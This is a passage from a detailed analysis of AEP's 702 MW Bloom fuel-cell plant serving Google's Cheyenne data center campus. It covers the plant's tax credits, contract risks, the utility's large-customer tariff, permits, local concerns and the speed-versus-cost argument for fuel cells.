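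Mihalik's deadline fits the older credit better. For tax purposes, a project can begin construction before anyone breaks ground, for example when its owner has paid at least 5 percent of its cost. Under Internal Revenue Service (IRS) guidance, the owner then generally has until the end of the fourth following calendar year to bring it into service without proving continuous work, so a project that began in 2024 has until the end of 2028. AEP signed its original agreement with Bloom in November 2024, six weeks before the older credit closed. That timing suggests AEP arranged for the fuel cells to count as a 2024 project, but the company has not confirmed it.

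The older credit is also worth 30 percent if the builder meets federal wage and apprenticeship rules, and 6 percent otherwise. Projects with enough American-made content can claim another 10 percentage points, which could matter here because Bloom makes the units in the United States.

How much a 30 percent credit would save depends on which costs count:

- If the full $4 billion qualifies, the credit is worth $1.2 billion, and the construction cost drops from $70 to $49 per MWh at 8 percent interest.
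- If only the $2.65 billion of fuel cells qualifies, the credit is worth $795 million, and the cost drops to $56.

The figure is probably between the two, because the credit covers installation and some supporting equipment but not every part of a site. The plant's owners would claim the credit, and may have passed the saving on to Google through a lower price. A separate federal credit for storing carbon dioxide could bring in more money.

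### Overruns, delays, gas and worn-out cells

**Construction cost.** AEP has already agreed on a price with Bloom for the fuel cells, so most of the uncertainty is probably in the other $1.35 billion. A 20 percent overrun there would add $270 million, or nearly $5 per MWh over the contract. AEP and the Basalt-advised funds would absorb that if Google pays a fixed price for electricity, but Google would pay it if the price follows the plant's actual cost.

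AEP has not said which arrangement applies, but it is willing to consider the second with other customers. Five days after naming Google, it announced a possible nuclear plant in Indiana with Amazon and the reactor company X-energy. *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy* (Walton, 2026) reports that Amazon's contract would cover the cost of the facility and its operations.

The June amendment shows that the customer compensates AEP for at least some of the delays the customer requests. AEP has not disclosed what it would owe Google if mistakes by AEP or Bloom delay the plant. A one-month delay to the whole plant would leave its owners with about $34 million in financing costs and no sales to cover them.

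The bigger danger is losing the tax credit. AEP plans to reach full service by December 2028, the same month as the credit's deadline. If it brings the plant into service in stages, a short delay might affect only the last fuel cells. A long delay could cost the owners hundreds of millions of dollars, unless Google has agreed to cover the loss.

The way the contract handles gas prices may be its most valuable undisclosed term. Each extra dollar per million Btu would add about $41 million a year to the fuel bill, so a rise from $3 to $6 that lasted for the whole contract would add almost $2.5 billion. Few sellers would promise a fixed electricity price for 20 years, because they can rarely fix the price of gas for nearly that long. Google probably pays for the gas, either directly or through an electricity price that changes with the gas price, but neither company has confirmed this.

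Fuel cells can underperform by using more gas than expected or by producing less electricity. If they used 10 percent more gas, the extra fuel would cost about $12 million a year at $3 gas. If availability dropped by 10 percentage points, the plant would lose about 615,000 MWh a year, which would have contributed $43 million toward its construction cost at $70 per MWh. The owners would therefore have more reason to worry about breakdowns than about efficiency, particularly if Google pays for the fuel.

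AEP's side would presumably hold Bloom's guarantees of output and efficiency, while Google would rely on the terms of the power purchase agreement. These may not match, and if Google can claim more for undelivered electricity than AEP can recover from Bloom, the plant's owners pay the difference.

Under Bloom's five-year schedule, every power module would be replaced three times during the contract. Owners usually buy this work from Bloom under a service agreement. AEP has not said whether it has signed one for Cheyenne, or whether the $2.65 billion includes any replacements. If the electricity price is fixed and the modules last only four years, either Bloom or the plant's owners would have to pay for a fourth round of replacements.

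The reported terms clearly require Google to pay for the electricity even if AI needs less computing than it expects or the campus opens late. The seller's remaining risk from weak demand is that Google cannot pay. AEP described the January customer as "high investment grade", meaning that credit-rating agencies think it very unlikely to default. That makes the contract useful security for the plant's lenders.

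### What AEP gets out of it

A utility normally builds a plant for customers in its territory and asks the state commission to include the cost in their bills. AEP has no such customers in Wyoming, and an unregulated subsidiary lets it build there without a commission setting its profit. The subsidiary also separates the project from AEP's regulated utilities, whose customers would otherwise have reason to object to paying for it.

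AEP's regulated businesses were earning a 9.2 percent return on shareholders' money in the second quarter. The subsidiary can try to negotiate a higher return, but if the project loses money, no commission will raise other customers' rates to cover the loss. This is why the compensation terms matter so much to AEP and Fehrman presented them as protections for "our shareholders".

The company is considering wider use of the approach. On the same call, Fehrman said it was evaluating a "GenCo", a generation company separate from its regulated networks, to serve very large customers.

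According to Ehsan, AEP's management expects the Cheyenne plant to contribute to earnings in 2027, more than a year before it is due to enter full service. The first fuel cells may start selling power that early, or AEP may be counting income it earns during construction.

AEP has not published a profit forecast for the plant. If the owners borrowed half of the $4 billion and earned 10 percent a year on the other half, AEP's 92 percent share of the profit would be $184 million a year. The company's 2026 forecast of $6.25 to $6.55 per share implies total earnings of about $3.5 billion, so the plant would add roughly 5 percent. The plant's profit would shrink over time as the owners recovered their investment.

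In July, Fehrman listed the fuel cells among more than $10 billion of possible projects outside AEP's $78 billion five-year investment plan. AEP raised the plan by 30 percent in October (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). Ehsan counts the Cheyenne plant as part of the new total of about $100 billion. At $4 billion, the plant would be about 4 percent of that total, a large project for AEP but not one the company's future depends on.

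### After year 20

Google is buying electricity, so Cheyenne Fuel Cell, LLC would still own the plant when the contract ends. Neither side has disclosed whether Google can extend the contract or buy the plant, or who would pay to clear the site.

If the owners replace the modules every five years, the fourth set would be wearing out at about the time Google's obligation to pay ends. To keep the plant running, they would need to buy an expensive fifth set, which they would be unlikely to do without a new contract.

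The cost estimate above assumes that the owners recover their whole investment within 20 years. They could then close the plant without losing money, and anything they earned by keeping it open would be extra profit. If AEP accepted a lower price in the hope of selling power after 2048, it bears a risk that Google's take-or-pay promise does not cover. By then Google might be the only practical buyer for a plant built to serve its campus, which would put Google in a strong position to negotiate an extension.

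## How the plant fits into the campus's power supply

The plant would be one of several power sources for Google's campus, which covers 716 acres about eight miles south of Cheyenne. Google plans four large data halls to hold the computers, along with offices and buildings for logistics and network equipment. Construction should finish by 2031, according to Baxtel, a data center directory.

Public accounts give two sizes for the campus, 1.8 GW and 2.7 GW, which appear to measure different things. In August, Black Hills was still describing a 1.8 GW data center. This figure is the load, the most power the campus would draw at once. Enerdata's *Black Hills signs deal with Google to supply 2.7 GW of power* (2026) gives 2.7 GW as the project's "total resource portfolio", the combined capacity of everything that could supply it. Some coverage treats 2.7 GW as the size of the campus. Google gave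 no figure in its November announcement.

The fuel cells' 702 MW is 26 percent of 2.7 GW and 39 percent of 1.8 GW. Their share of the energy could be even higher, because they would run almost constantly while some of the other equipment stays in reserve. If the campus drew 80 percent of 1.8 GW on average, it would use about 12.6 million MWh a year, and the fuel cells' 5.84 million MWh would be 46 percent of that.

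It is less clear what Google's $17 billion covers. Telecompaper describes it as the value of the whole project with Tallgrass Energy, Black Hills, AEP and the developer Related Digital. But Tallgrass expects to spend more than $7 billion on power generation, AEP about $4 billion and Black Hills $1.8 billion. If the $17 billion included all three, only about $4 billion would remain for four very large data halls. By a common rule of thumb, a data center without its computers costs $10 million or more per megawatt, which comes to about $18 billion for 1.8 GW. The $17 billion is therefore more likely to be Google's own spending, mostly on buildings and their equipment.

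### How Google took over the site

The AI infrastructure company Crusoe and the pipeline company Tallgrass started the project. In 2025, they announced a 1.8 GW campus that could grow to 10 GW. Wyoming Public Media (2025) noted that 1.8 GW could power more than a million homes, far more than Wyoming has. Crusoe would build the data center, then called Project Jade, and Tallgrass would build the power plants next door. According to the trade site Construction Owners, the companies also promoted the campus's closeness to Tallgrass's carbon storage operation.

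Crusoe left the project in June 2026. On 9 June it announced that it had paused work at its customer's request. The next morning, Black Hills Corp. (2026) told investors that the project "has not been paused", that Crusoe was no longer the development partner, and that service should begin in early 2028. Both statements can be true, since the project could continue without Crusoe. According to measuredai, Bloomberg reported that Google had raised concerns about Crusoe's costs and timetable.

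On 30 June, a Google subsidiary, Jupiter Star Holdings, filed a new site plan with Laramie County as the project's developer and owner. Google renamed the campus Project Tembo and made it smaller:

- It cut the number of data halls from five to four.
- Total floor area fell from 4.0 million to 3.08 million square feet.
- The peak construction workforce for the data center fell from 5,000 to 2,500.

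AEP's customer asked for more time on the fuel-cell contract in the same month. The change of developer may well have been the reason, though neither side has confirmed it. Linn Evans, the chief executive of Black Hills, said in August that his company had negotiated with the "hyperscale end user", the technology company that would use the site, from "essentially day 1". His account makes it more likely that Google was also AEP's unnamed customer in January.

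### Who supplies what

Google wants firm power, which is available at any hour, whatever the weather. Gas turbines and fuel cells provide it as long as gas arrives and the equipment works. The campus would get its power from both grid service and a microgrid. Grid service is electricity that the utility delivers over the public network from any plant connected to it. A microgrid is a local network of generators and users that can run separately from the public grid.

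Black Hills is to provide up to 590 MW of grid service and manage roughly 2.1 GW through a microgrid, which together make up the 2.7 GW. Its agreements with Google run through 2048, and Enerdata reports that demand should ramp up between 2027 and 2030. Black Hills also plans to spend $1.8 billion on new gas-fired generation for the campus (Pattanaik, 2026, *Black Hills to invest $1.8bn in gas power for Google data centre*).

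Tallgrass is building its plant, the Cheyenne Power Hub, on 659 acres beside the data center. Two combined-cycle units would generate most of the plant's power. Smaller simple-cycle turbines, derived from jet engines, would supply the first buildings until the combined-cycle units are ready, then serve as backup.

| Supplier | Equipment or service | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP and the Basalt-advised funds | Bloom fuel cells | 702 MW | 20-year contract; conditions due by December 2026 |
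| Tallgrass | Two combined-cycle gas units | 1,160 MW at Cheyenne's altitude | Air permit issued July 2026 |
| Tallgrass | Smaller simple-cycle turbines | About 1,040 MW permitted; 670 MW under a proposed change | Mix of machines not final in August |
| Black Hills | Grid service | Up to 590 MW | Agreements through 2048 |
| Black Hills | New gas-fired generation, $1.8 billion | Perhaps 600–900 MW, estimated from the cost | Planned |

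The rows add up to well over 2.7 GW because some overlap. For example, Black Hills's new plants may supply much of its grid service. Spending $1.8 billion on 590 MW would come to about $3,050 per kilowatt, close to the top of the range utilities were budgeting for gas plants in 2025.

### Are the fuel cells part of the microgrid?

The fuel cells are almost certainly part of the 2.1 GW that Black Hills manages through the microgrid. They serve this project, so they should count toward its total portfolio of 2.7 GW, and at 702 MW they are too large to fit within the other part of it, the 590 MW of grid service. The fuel cells and the two combined-cycle units would supply 1,862 MW of the microgrid's 2.1 GW, and some of the smaller turbines could supply the remaining 240 MW or so.

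In July 2026, Tallgrass's subsidiary described the site in a filing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power sales. According to measuredai's account of the filing, lines from the fuel cells and the turbines all run to one substation on Tallgrass's land. About twenty lines, each a mile and a half long, carry power from there to the data center without entering Black Hills's transmission network. Two half-mile lines connect the substation to the public grid, with equipment that limits the flow onto the grid to 600 MW.

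Tallgrass told FERC in the filing that Black Hills would buy all the output of the turbines and the fuel cells and resell it to the data center. But AEP has told its investors that Google is buying all the fuel cells' output.

Both descriptions could be true if the deal is a sleeved contract, in which a customer agrees on a price with a power plant's owner, and the local utility takes the electricity and passes it on for a fee. Companies often need such contracts because utilities like Black Hills generally have the sole right to serve customers in their area. Under this arrangement, Google would rely on AEP's side to make the electricity and on Black Hills to deliver it, even though the plant is next door.

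The filing predates the October agreements, so the parties may have changed the arrangement. The plant has changed since August, when measuredai put the fuel cells connecting to the site at about 650 MW, not 702 MW.

### Why the campus needs more capacity than it uses

A customer that wants firm power needs spare capacity to cover breakdowns and maintenance. The largest single machines at Cheyenne would be the two combined-cycle units, at 580 MW each. If one failed while the campus was drawing its full 1,800 MW, the other sources would still cover it:

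2,700 MW − 580 MW = 2,120 MW

That leaves 320 MW to spare. Without grid service, the microgrid would have 2,100 − 580 = 1,520 MW, which is 280 MW too little. The 590 MW limit on grid service is almost exactly the size of one large unit, which suggests that Google wants the service at least partly as backup.

Black Hills requires large customers to have capacity equal to at least 115 percent of their peak monthly load. A peak load of 1,800 MW would require 2,070 MW, and losing one large unit would leave 1,490 MW. Google would therefore need more than the minimum capacity to keep every computer running through such a failure.

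The replacement power also has to arrive in time, and even fast-starting turbines take several minutes to reach full output. The campus plans include batteries on Google's side of the meter. Covering the loss of 580 MW for ten minutes would take about 97 MWh of storage if no other generator had power to spare.

The fuel-cell plant would normally lose only a few modules at a time, but a gas interruption could stop them all. The fuel cells and Tallgrass's turbines depend on the same branch pipeline, so a break there could leave the campus with 590 MW of grid service, about a third of its full load, plus whatever its batteries and backup generators could supply. Adding more gas equipment at the site would not solve that problem.

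The pipeline also appears too small to run everything at once. With the fuel cells and both large units at full output, it would have enough gas left for about 530 MW of simple-cycle turbines, half of what the July air permit allows. Total output would then be about 2.4 GW, well above the expected load.

### What Google has promised to pay for

Google has promised to pay for 100 percent of the power it uses, in response to the common objection that other customers end up paying for data centers. MATR's news summary *Google Commits $17 Billion to Wyoming Data Center Expansion* (2026) reports that Google also promised to pay for infrastructure that its growth requires, but incorrectly gives the fuel cells' 702 MW as the size of the data center.

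In its simplest sense, the promise covers the cost of generating electricity, including fuel. Power lines are a separate cost. Google is paying for the new Robinson Substation, which costs about $20.5 million and connects the site to the public grid. Google would also have to help pay for the shared network under the rules described below.

The phrase "the power we use" less clearly covers backup capacity, because much of it will sit idle. The utility's rules partly address this by requiring Google to secure its own spare capacity. The take-or-pay contract does something similar for the fuel cells, since it requires the buyer to pay for power even if it doesn't take it.

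Google used broader wording in Minnesota, where it is also planning a data center, promising to pay "all costs associated with our electric service". That more clearly includes power lines and reserve plants, which customers have to pay for even when they use little electricity.

Neither version covers indirect effects, such as higher gas prices for other people. Ehsan points out that the Wyoming promise applies only to this site. A company announcement is also weaker protection than a contract or a state-approved tariff, so other customers will mostly have to rely on the terms that Black Hills and its regulators enforce.

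### The utility's rules for large customers

Cheyenne Light, Fuel and Power, the Black Hills utility in Cheyenne, is small relative to Google's campus. Its customers' combined demand peaked at a record 439 MW in July 2026, and the campus alone would need about four times as much. The utility is also working on 3 GW of near-term data center projects and sees another 2.5 GW as possible, according to *Bright Horizon utility lands Microsoft data center deals amid Wyoming buildout* (Howland, 2026). Bright Horizon is the utility's parent group.

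The utility had about 41,000 customers when it first wrote its rules for data centers. If Google left and the utility charged those customers for the whole $1.8 billion of new generation, they would owe an average of about $44,000 each. Regulators would be unlikely to allow that, but even a small part of the cost would be a burden on them.

The utility wrote those rules, called the Large Power Contract Service tariff, for a Microsoft data center. It filed them in 2015, and the Wyoming Public Service Commission approved them the next year, describing the tariff as the start of "a controlled experiment". They work in three main ways:

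- Each large customer pays the costs that the utility incurs to serve it, and does not share the power plants that supply everyone else.
- It must secure enough generating capacity to cover its peak load plus 15 percent, from its own plants, the market or plants the utility builds for it.
- The utility negotiates a separate contract with each customer, and the commission reviews whether the plan protects other customers.

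Google's contract under the tariff took effect in September 2026, according to Baxtel's *Google*, a directory entry for the first data hall. Before that, Google had been advancing cash so that Black Hills could reserve generating equipment with long delivery times before it had to commit its own money. Black Hills held $285 million of these advances at the end of June, and the two companies then raised the limit to $377 million. The advances were refundable, and Black Hills said it would borrow and issue shares to repay them if the agreement lapsed.

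In June, the utility proposed a further charge for transmission, the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances. Large customers would pay the full cost of new lines built for them and a share of the cost of the common network. They would also have to give binding ten-year forecasts of their demand, post collateral and pay a fee if they left. By August, Google and Microsoft had joined the case, and the commission had not yet ruled.

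### Are other customers protected?

The best argument that they are comes from the tariff's record. In an interview for *How Black Hills Energy Is Preparing For Surge* (Jean, 2026), Black Hills vice president Wes Ashton described the principle as "the cost-causer is the cost-payer". Black Hills already serves about a dozen data center sites and has asked for only one base-rate increase in the past decade. Ashton argues that data centers have helped keep rates steady by paying for network improvements. State regulators, consumer advocates and legislators have often praised the tariff.

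The utility's wholesale transmission rates provide some further evidence. Since 2025, the utility has left equipment that serves only one large customer out of those rates. In the first year, this kept $78.8 million of equipment out of the rates that other network users pay, according to measuredai.

But the tariff's hardest test would be a large customer cutting back or leaving, and Jean notes that this has not happened yet. A decade of growth shows that the tariff can share out the costs of growing customers, but it is little evidence of what would happen if one customer four times the size of the present system changed its plans.

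Cale Case, a state senator and economist, asked in Cowboy State Daily's *Huge Cheyenne Data Center Grows To 2.7 Gigawatts* (2026) what would happen if the campus's own generation fell short. He worried that Black Hills might suddenly have to supply a data center when it was already buying expensive power for its existing customers.

Even if Google pays for all the power it uses, its demand can raise the price for other customers. Suppose Black Hills is buying 200 MW for its other customers at $100 per MWh when one of the large turbines fails. If Google's extra demand pushes the market price to $150, those customers pay another $10,000 an hour, or $240,000 a day. A tariff that only tracks the cost of Google's own purchases would not make Google cover that increase.

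**Gas prices.** At the average load assumed above, with combined-cycle units supplying the power that the fuel cells do not, the campus would use about 230,000 million Btu of gas a day, roughly a quarter of one percent of US consumption. That is too little to move the national price much on its own, but the local effect could be larger if pipelines in the region are full. A home that uses 80 million Btu a year would pay $8 more a year for every 10-cent rise in the price per million Btu. Neither Google's pledge nor the utility's tariff would compensate households for this, but the likely cost to each is small.

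The proposed charge would divide the cost of the shared transmission network according to each customer's load, but most of the campus's electricity would not travel over that network. Google's share would therefore depend on how the utility counts Google's load. If the utility counted only 590 MW of grid service, against 439 MW for all other customers, Google would pay 57 percent of a shared upgrade. If it counted the full 1,800 MW, Google would pay 80 percent. On a $100 million upgrade, the other customers, which include other data centers, would pay $43 million in the first case and $20 million in the second.

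The fuel cells create little risk that local customers will have to pay for an abandoned plant. AEP's subsidiary has no captive customers in Wyoming, and AEP's chief financial officer has said the company can hand the fuel cells back to its customer at cost plus about 10 percent if the deal fails, according to measuredai. The risk is larger for the plants that Black Hills itself plans to own. If Black Hills spread their $1.8 billion cost evenly over 30 years from 2029, it would still have $600 million to recover when its agreements with Google end in 2048. The contract could prevent that by requiring Google to pay off the plants sooner or to pay a large enough exit fee.

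The rules protect other customers fairly well against the direct cost of serving Google, but less well against effects that reach them through market prices. The greatest remaining risk is an early or expensive departure, which the tariff has no record of handling.

### Permits

Laramie County approved the industrial zoning without conditions in October 2025. On 6 January 2026, its commissioners unanimously approved the site plans for Crusoe's data center and for the power plants. *Wyoming County Approves What Could Become the Largest Data Center in US*, a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, highlighted the project's possible effects on emissions and water supplies.

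AEP leased the land for the fuel-cell yards from Tallgrass in January. The site's air permit, which the state issued on 2 July, also covers the fuel cells, and its 900 MW limit leaves room for all 702 MW. Tallgrass must set up a network of air monitors within 180 days of starting the plant and run it for at least three years. The monitoring matters because the plant would bring some pollutants close to their air quality limits. Fine particles, for example, would reach 96 percent of the annual standard in the permit's computer modeling.

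Less than three weeks after receiving the permit, Tallgrass applied to change it. The new plan would raise the number of turbines from 42 to 56 but lower their total capacity from 2.2 GW to 1.83 GW. It would keep the two large units and replace the smaller ones.

Wyoming also has an Industrial Siting Council, which reviews how very large projects affect nearby communities, including their housing, roads and public services. A $4 billion plant would normally be large enough to need the council's approval. In August, measuredai published a detailed account of the project's permits that listed no siting decision for the fuel cells.

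Google needs its own permits for the data center. The January vote covered Crusoe's larger plan, and Crusoe's builder gave up the site's stormwater permit in June. Baxtel's entry for the first data hall lists large-scale grading as early as late 2026 and building construction in 2027.

### The local debate

Just before Google announced the data center, voters across the US decided 41 ballot measures related to data centers, and all but one went against the industry, according to Reuters' *Google plans $17 billion Wyoming data center amid rising threats of curbs* (2026). Google had consulted more than 200 local residents, MATR reports. In *Data centers may be far from the savior*, a column for the news site WyoFile, Drake (2026) urged local and state governments in Wyoming to address public concerns about water and electricity.

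Google plans to cool the data halls with air and promised at a September open house to replenish the local watershed, according to *Google promises to replenish local watershed at open house in Cheyenne* (McCollum, 2026). At the January hearing, Crusoe's side told commissioners that each data hall would use less water than three households after the initial fill of its cooling system. Assuming each household uses 100,000 gallons a year, four halls would together use less than 1.2 million gallons a year.

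The campus's permanent industrial well has a permit for up to 315 million gallons a year, about 260 times as much. Actual use may be lower, but residents have reason to ask why the limit is so high. The first reports of metered use from the production wells are due in February 2027.

The industrial park covers 1,375 acres that had been ranch land for decades. McCollum describes the surroundings as rural, with private and state-owned farmland and a solar field. Tallgrass bought the land from a grazing association in December 2025 and about 640 more acres in July, which could make room for expansion. Google would own the buildings but not the land under them.

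Air cooling saves water but needs many large fans, whose noise often draws complaints near data centers. The turbines would add to the noise. The fuel cells should be among the quieter parts of the site because they have no large rotating machinery, though they also need blowers. The site is rural, so it has fewer neighbors, but they are used to less background noise than people in a city.

**Jobs and taxes.** The data center and Tallgrass's power plants could together need more than 5,000 construction workers if their busiest periods coincide, which would bring business to Cheyenne and put pressure on its housing. Google has also promised local tax payments and grants for science and technical education (Udinmwen, 2026, *Google pledges millions in local taxes and STEM grants for Wyoming project*). *Community perks for $17B Google data centers in Wyoming seen as ‘vague’* (Merzbach, 2026)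 reported that Google was still working out the details of its investment in local education and workers.

Electricity taxes could bring in more than the grants. If the fuel cells' output sold for $91 per MWh, the price estimated above without a tax credit, each percentage point of sales tax would raise about $5.3 million a year. But Case expects the legislature eventually to replace local sales taxes on electricity with a gross receipts tax, which sellers pay on their revenue. Cheyenne has done well under the present system, and its gain from Google's campus may depend on how the state distributes the new tax.

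## Why buy fuel cells: the argument from speed

By the estimates above, electricity from the Cheyenne plant would cost about $91 per MWh before any tax credit, against about $54 from a new combined-cycle plant on the same site. Companies that sell and buy fuel cells usually justify the difference by the time they save. Their argument has four steps:

- Data centers need power sooner than utilities can connect them to the grid.
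- The makers of large gas turbines have sold their output years ahead.
- Fuel cells leave the factory as small, identical units, so they arrive sooner.
- Power that arrives early is worth a higher price.

AEP has made a similar argument since its original announcement, which offered fuel cells to large customers who needed to start up quickly "while the grid is built out" (AEP, 2024). RTO Insider's headline, *AEP Adding Fuel Cells as Temporary Data Center Power*, suggests the trade press saw this as a stopgap. Google's 20-year contract makes the higher price harder to justify, because Google gains from an early start only once but pays that price for the whole term.

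### The wait for the grid

In 2024, AEP expected 20 GW of new demand in its territory by the end of the decade, according to Utility Dive. Morningstar analyst Brett Castelli wrote at the time that connecting to the grid sometimes took several years. Bloom's chief executive, KR Sridhar, said in October 2026 that data centers had overwhelmed the grid, but he has a commercial interest in that claim because Bloom sells an alternative to grid power.

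In June 2026, Black Hills expected to start serving the Cheyenne campus in early 2028, before the fuel cells are due to reach full capacity. But the grid is too small to supply the whole campus. Black Hills has agreed to provide up to 590 MW of grid service, while the campus may draw 1,800 MW, and neither company has given a date by which the public network could carry the rest. Google therefore needed a large amount of generation on the site, though not necessarily fuel cells.

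### The wait for turbines

Castelli put the wait between ordering a gas turbine and receiving it at three years in 2024. The wait now seems longer. Patel reports that by July 2026, AEP had secured about 13 GW of turbines for use through 2031 and was reserving others for as late as 2035.

Those dates probably overstate the wait, because a utility spreads its deliveries over the years when it expects to need them. But they do show how much of the makers' future output early buyers have already reserved. Even after delivery, a combined-cycle plant needs a boiler, a steam turbine and months of installation and testing before it can run.

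Smaller turbines and piston engines usually arrive sooner than large turbines, which weakens the case for fuel cells. A customer who cares only about speed can probably find something cheaper. But Bloom's equipment is faster to get than a combined-cycle plant and more efficient than a simple-cycle turbine, so a customer who wants both speed and efficiency has a good reason to choose it.

### How quickly fuel cells have arrived elsewhere

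Bloom executives said in 2024 that customers could have fuel cells running in as little as six to nine months. Bloom has since reported finishing one installation for Oracle, the software and cloud company, in 55 days instead of the planned 90, according to Converge Digest.

董's *晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元！*, a Chinese report on Bloom's October call with investors, gives a second example. In New Jersey, where Bloom is supplying the cloud company Nebius, local planners approved the fuel cells within three months of the contract, and the first power was ready two months later.

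Both accounts come from Bloom, the seller, and the Nebius one describes the first power at a site, which may be a small part of the total. They are good evidence that Bloom can start supplying power quickly, but much weaker evidence of how long it would take to supply 702 MW.

### Why Cheyenne takes three years

AEP bought the fuel cells on 4 January 2026 and plans to have the whole plant running by the end of 2028, about three years later. That is four to six times as long as Bloom's six to nine months, and about the same as Castelli's 2024 figure for the delivery of a turbine.

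Some of the power may come earlier, since AEP expects earnings from the plant in 2027. If capacity grew steadily from zero at the start of 2027 to 702 MW at the end of 2028, it would average 351 MW, and over those two years Google would receive as much electricity as the finished plant could produce in one. If most of the fuel cells started up in late 2028, Google would receive very little before the plant was finished. AEP has not published a schedule that shows when they will start up.

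Manufacturing is probably not the reason it takes three years. Bloom aims to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year. At that rate, 702 MW would take a little over four months, and at half that rate, less than nine. Bloom's finance chief, Simon Edwards, said in July that neither capacity nor the supply chain was holding the company back, according to 华尔街见闻's *“AI能源妖股”Bloom单季营收首破十亿美元*. In October, Bloom's managers said the timing of its sales depended on when customers were ready.

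Permits took some of the time. Wyoming issued the site's air permit six months after AEP bought the equipment. 董 reports that Sridhar promoted Bloom's fuel cells on the October call as needing no air permit. That may be true of small installations in some places, but the Cheyenne permit covers the fuel cells, and Bloom's much larger New Mexico project needs one too.

AEP also has to prepare 87 acres of yards and connect the servers to a substation, and Tallgrass has to finish the branch pipeline. A pipeline takes just as long to build whether it feeds a fuel cell or a turbine. AEP may have to manage more of the installation itself. Among the risks listed with its second-quarter results, Bloom Energy (2026) mentions a shift toward a "consult only model" at large sites, which presumably means advising the customer's contractors instead of doing the work.

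Google's schedule may matter more than any of these. Construction of the first data hall is not expected until 2027. AI companies elsewhere have been bringing their fuel-cell deliveries forward, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bloom Energy (BE) Q3 2026* (2026). But in June the customer at Cheyenne asked for a later deadline, and Google filed its new plan for the campus that same month.

Google would gain nothing from electricity that arrived before its computers, and might have to pay for that electricity under a take-or-pay contract. The end of 2028 also appears to be the deadline for AEP's tax credit, so the target date may reflect that deadline rather than how fast AEP could go.

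### Would a turbine have come later?

A turbine ordered on the same day would probably have come later than the fuel cells if the buyer had joined the back of the queue. Assume delivery four years after the order, in early 2030, which is within the range of AEP's reservations. With another year for installation, the plant would have started in early 2031, about two years after the fuel cells are due to be finished.

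AEP, however, had already reserved turbines. It could perhaps have used some of them in Wyoming, but its regulated customers would then have had to wait longer for turbines.

Tallgrass's plant next door is a better counterexample. Its smaller turbines are due to supply the first buildings, so Google's first on-site power may well come from turbines. But more large turbines were hard to get, and the fuel cells offered another 702 MW by 2028. This narrower speed argument is fairly convincing, provided Google's data halls are ready to use the power.

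### What an extra year is worth

Suppose Google could choose between the fuel cells and an otherwise identical combined-cycle plant that started a year later. How much would 702 MW of computing have to earn in the extra year to repay the higher price of electricity? The calculation assumes that:

- the plant delivers 5.84 million MWh a year, and Google uses all of it;
- fuel-cell electricity costs $37 per MWh more, the gap between $91 and $54, for 20 years;
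- Google values future money at an interest rate of 8 percent, which makes 20 equal annual payments worth 9.82 times one payment today;
- the data halls are ready when the fuel cells are.

The extra electricity cost is:

5.84 million MWh × $37 ≈ $216 million a year

$216 million × 9.82 ≈ $2.1 billion over the contract, in today's money

The computers would therefore have to make a profit of about $2.1 billion in the extra year, or $363 for each megawatt-hour they use, after covering their own cost, other running costs and electricity at the cheaper price. With the full 30 percent tax credit, the fuel cells' price drops to $70 a megawatt-hour, the gap shrinks to $16 and the profit needed falls to about $0.9 billion.

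The answer depends heavily on how much earlier the fuel cells arrive:

| Extra price of fuel-cell power | Profit rate needed if six months earlier | If one year earlier | If two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16 per MWh | $1.8 billion a year | $0.9 billion a year | $0.5 billion a year |
| $37 per MWh | $4.2 billion a year | $2.1 billion a year | $1.1 billion a year |

Sridhar quoted Nvidia's chief executive as saying that delaying a one-gigawatt data center loses $10 billion in revenue per quarter, which scales to $28 billion a year for 702 MW. Both men have an interest in a high estimate, because their companies sell to data centers that want to open quickly. The figure is also revenue, most of which would go on chips and other costs. But if only a tenth of it were profit, the fuel cells would make up for their higher price by arriving nine months earlier, or four months earlier with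 the full tax credit.

The cost of idle computers provides a rough check that doesn't rely on either man's figure. If the chips for 702 MW cost $20 billion and lost their value evenly over five years, leaving them unused for a year would waste $4 billion. This loss applies mainly to unexpected delays, since a company that knows its power will be late can order its chips later.

A delay might also only postpone Google's profits. If the campus opened and closed a year late, it would still earn profits for 20 years. At 8 percent interest, postponing 20 equal years of profit by one year costs about 73 percent of one year's profit. The campus would then need to earn $2.9 billion a year, rather than $2.1 billion, to justify the fuel cells.

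Either sum is small for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Ehsan puts its capital spending at $51.36 billion in the third quarter, so $2.1 billion is less than four days of spending at that rate. The price is easy to defend if the fuel cells bring a year of useful computing forward, but that assumption is the argument's weak point.

### Can Bloom make enough of them?

In October 2025, Bloom's managers said they were doubling the company's manufacturing capacity to 2 GW a year by December 2026 (Kindig 2025). They expected the expansion to support up to four times Bloom's revenue at the time, according to Barchart. The plan implies that Bloom could make about 1 GW a year in 2025. Sridhar had suggested a higher figure a year earlier, when he described a factory able to deliver "GWs of products per year", according to EnergyTech's *AEP Orders up to 1 GW in Fuel Cells*.

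The expansion was still under way this autumn. Bloom spent $231 million on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, mostly at its factories in Fremont, California, and Newark, Delaware. That was four times its total for 2025, and it spent about two-thirds of the money in the third quarter. Edwards warned that the cost of starting new production lines would hold down profit margins in 2027.

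Bloom's sales give a rough idea of its actual output. Its product revenue passed $1 billion in the third quarter. At the price AEP appears to have paid, about $3,800 per kilowatt, that would equal sales of around 265 MW for the quarter, or just over 1 GW a year. Other customers may pay less, in which case Bloom is producing more fuel cells. Even so, its output was probably still some way below 2 GW a year.

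Bloom Energy (2026) reported an order backlog of about $20 billion in February. About $6 billion of that was for products, and most of the rest was presumably for long-term service. If the $6 billion included AEP's January order for Cheyenne, that order made up 44 percent of it. By October, the backlog was still growing faster than revenue.

Replacement modules will also take up factory space. If modules last five years, every gigawatt Bloom installs will eventually need about 200 MW of replacement modules a year. It is unclear whether the 2 GW target allows for that.

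### How Cheyenne compares with Bloom's other deals

The announced sizes of Bloom's deals include both firm orders and much looser plans. In April, Bloom Energy (2026) announced that Oracle intended to buy up to 2.8 GW of fuel cells, but only 1.2 GW was under contract. Bloomberg's *Oracle Agrees to Buy Power From Bloom for AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that Oracle is to use the contracted 1.2 GW in 2026 and 2027, and quoted an Evercore analyst who saw the deal as proof of gigawatt-scale demand. Bloom also gave Oracle a warrant, a right to buy Bloom shares, so Oracle may profit if its orders raise their price. That makes the deal slightly weaker evidence of what the fuel cells are worth to a customer.

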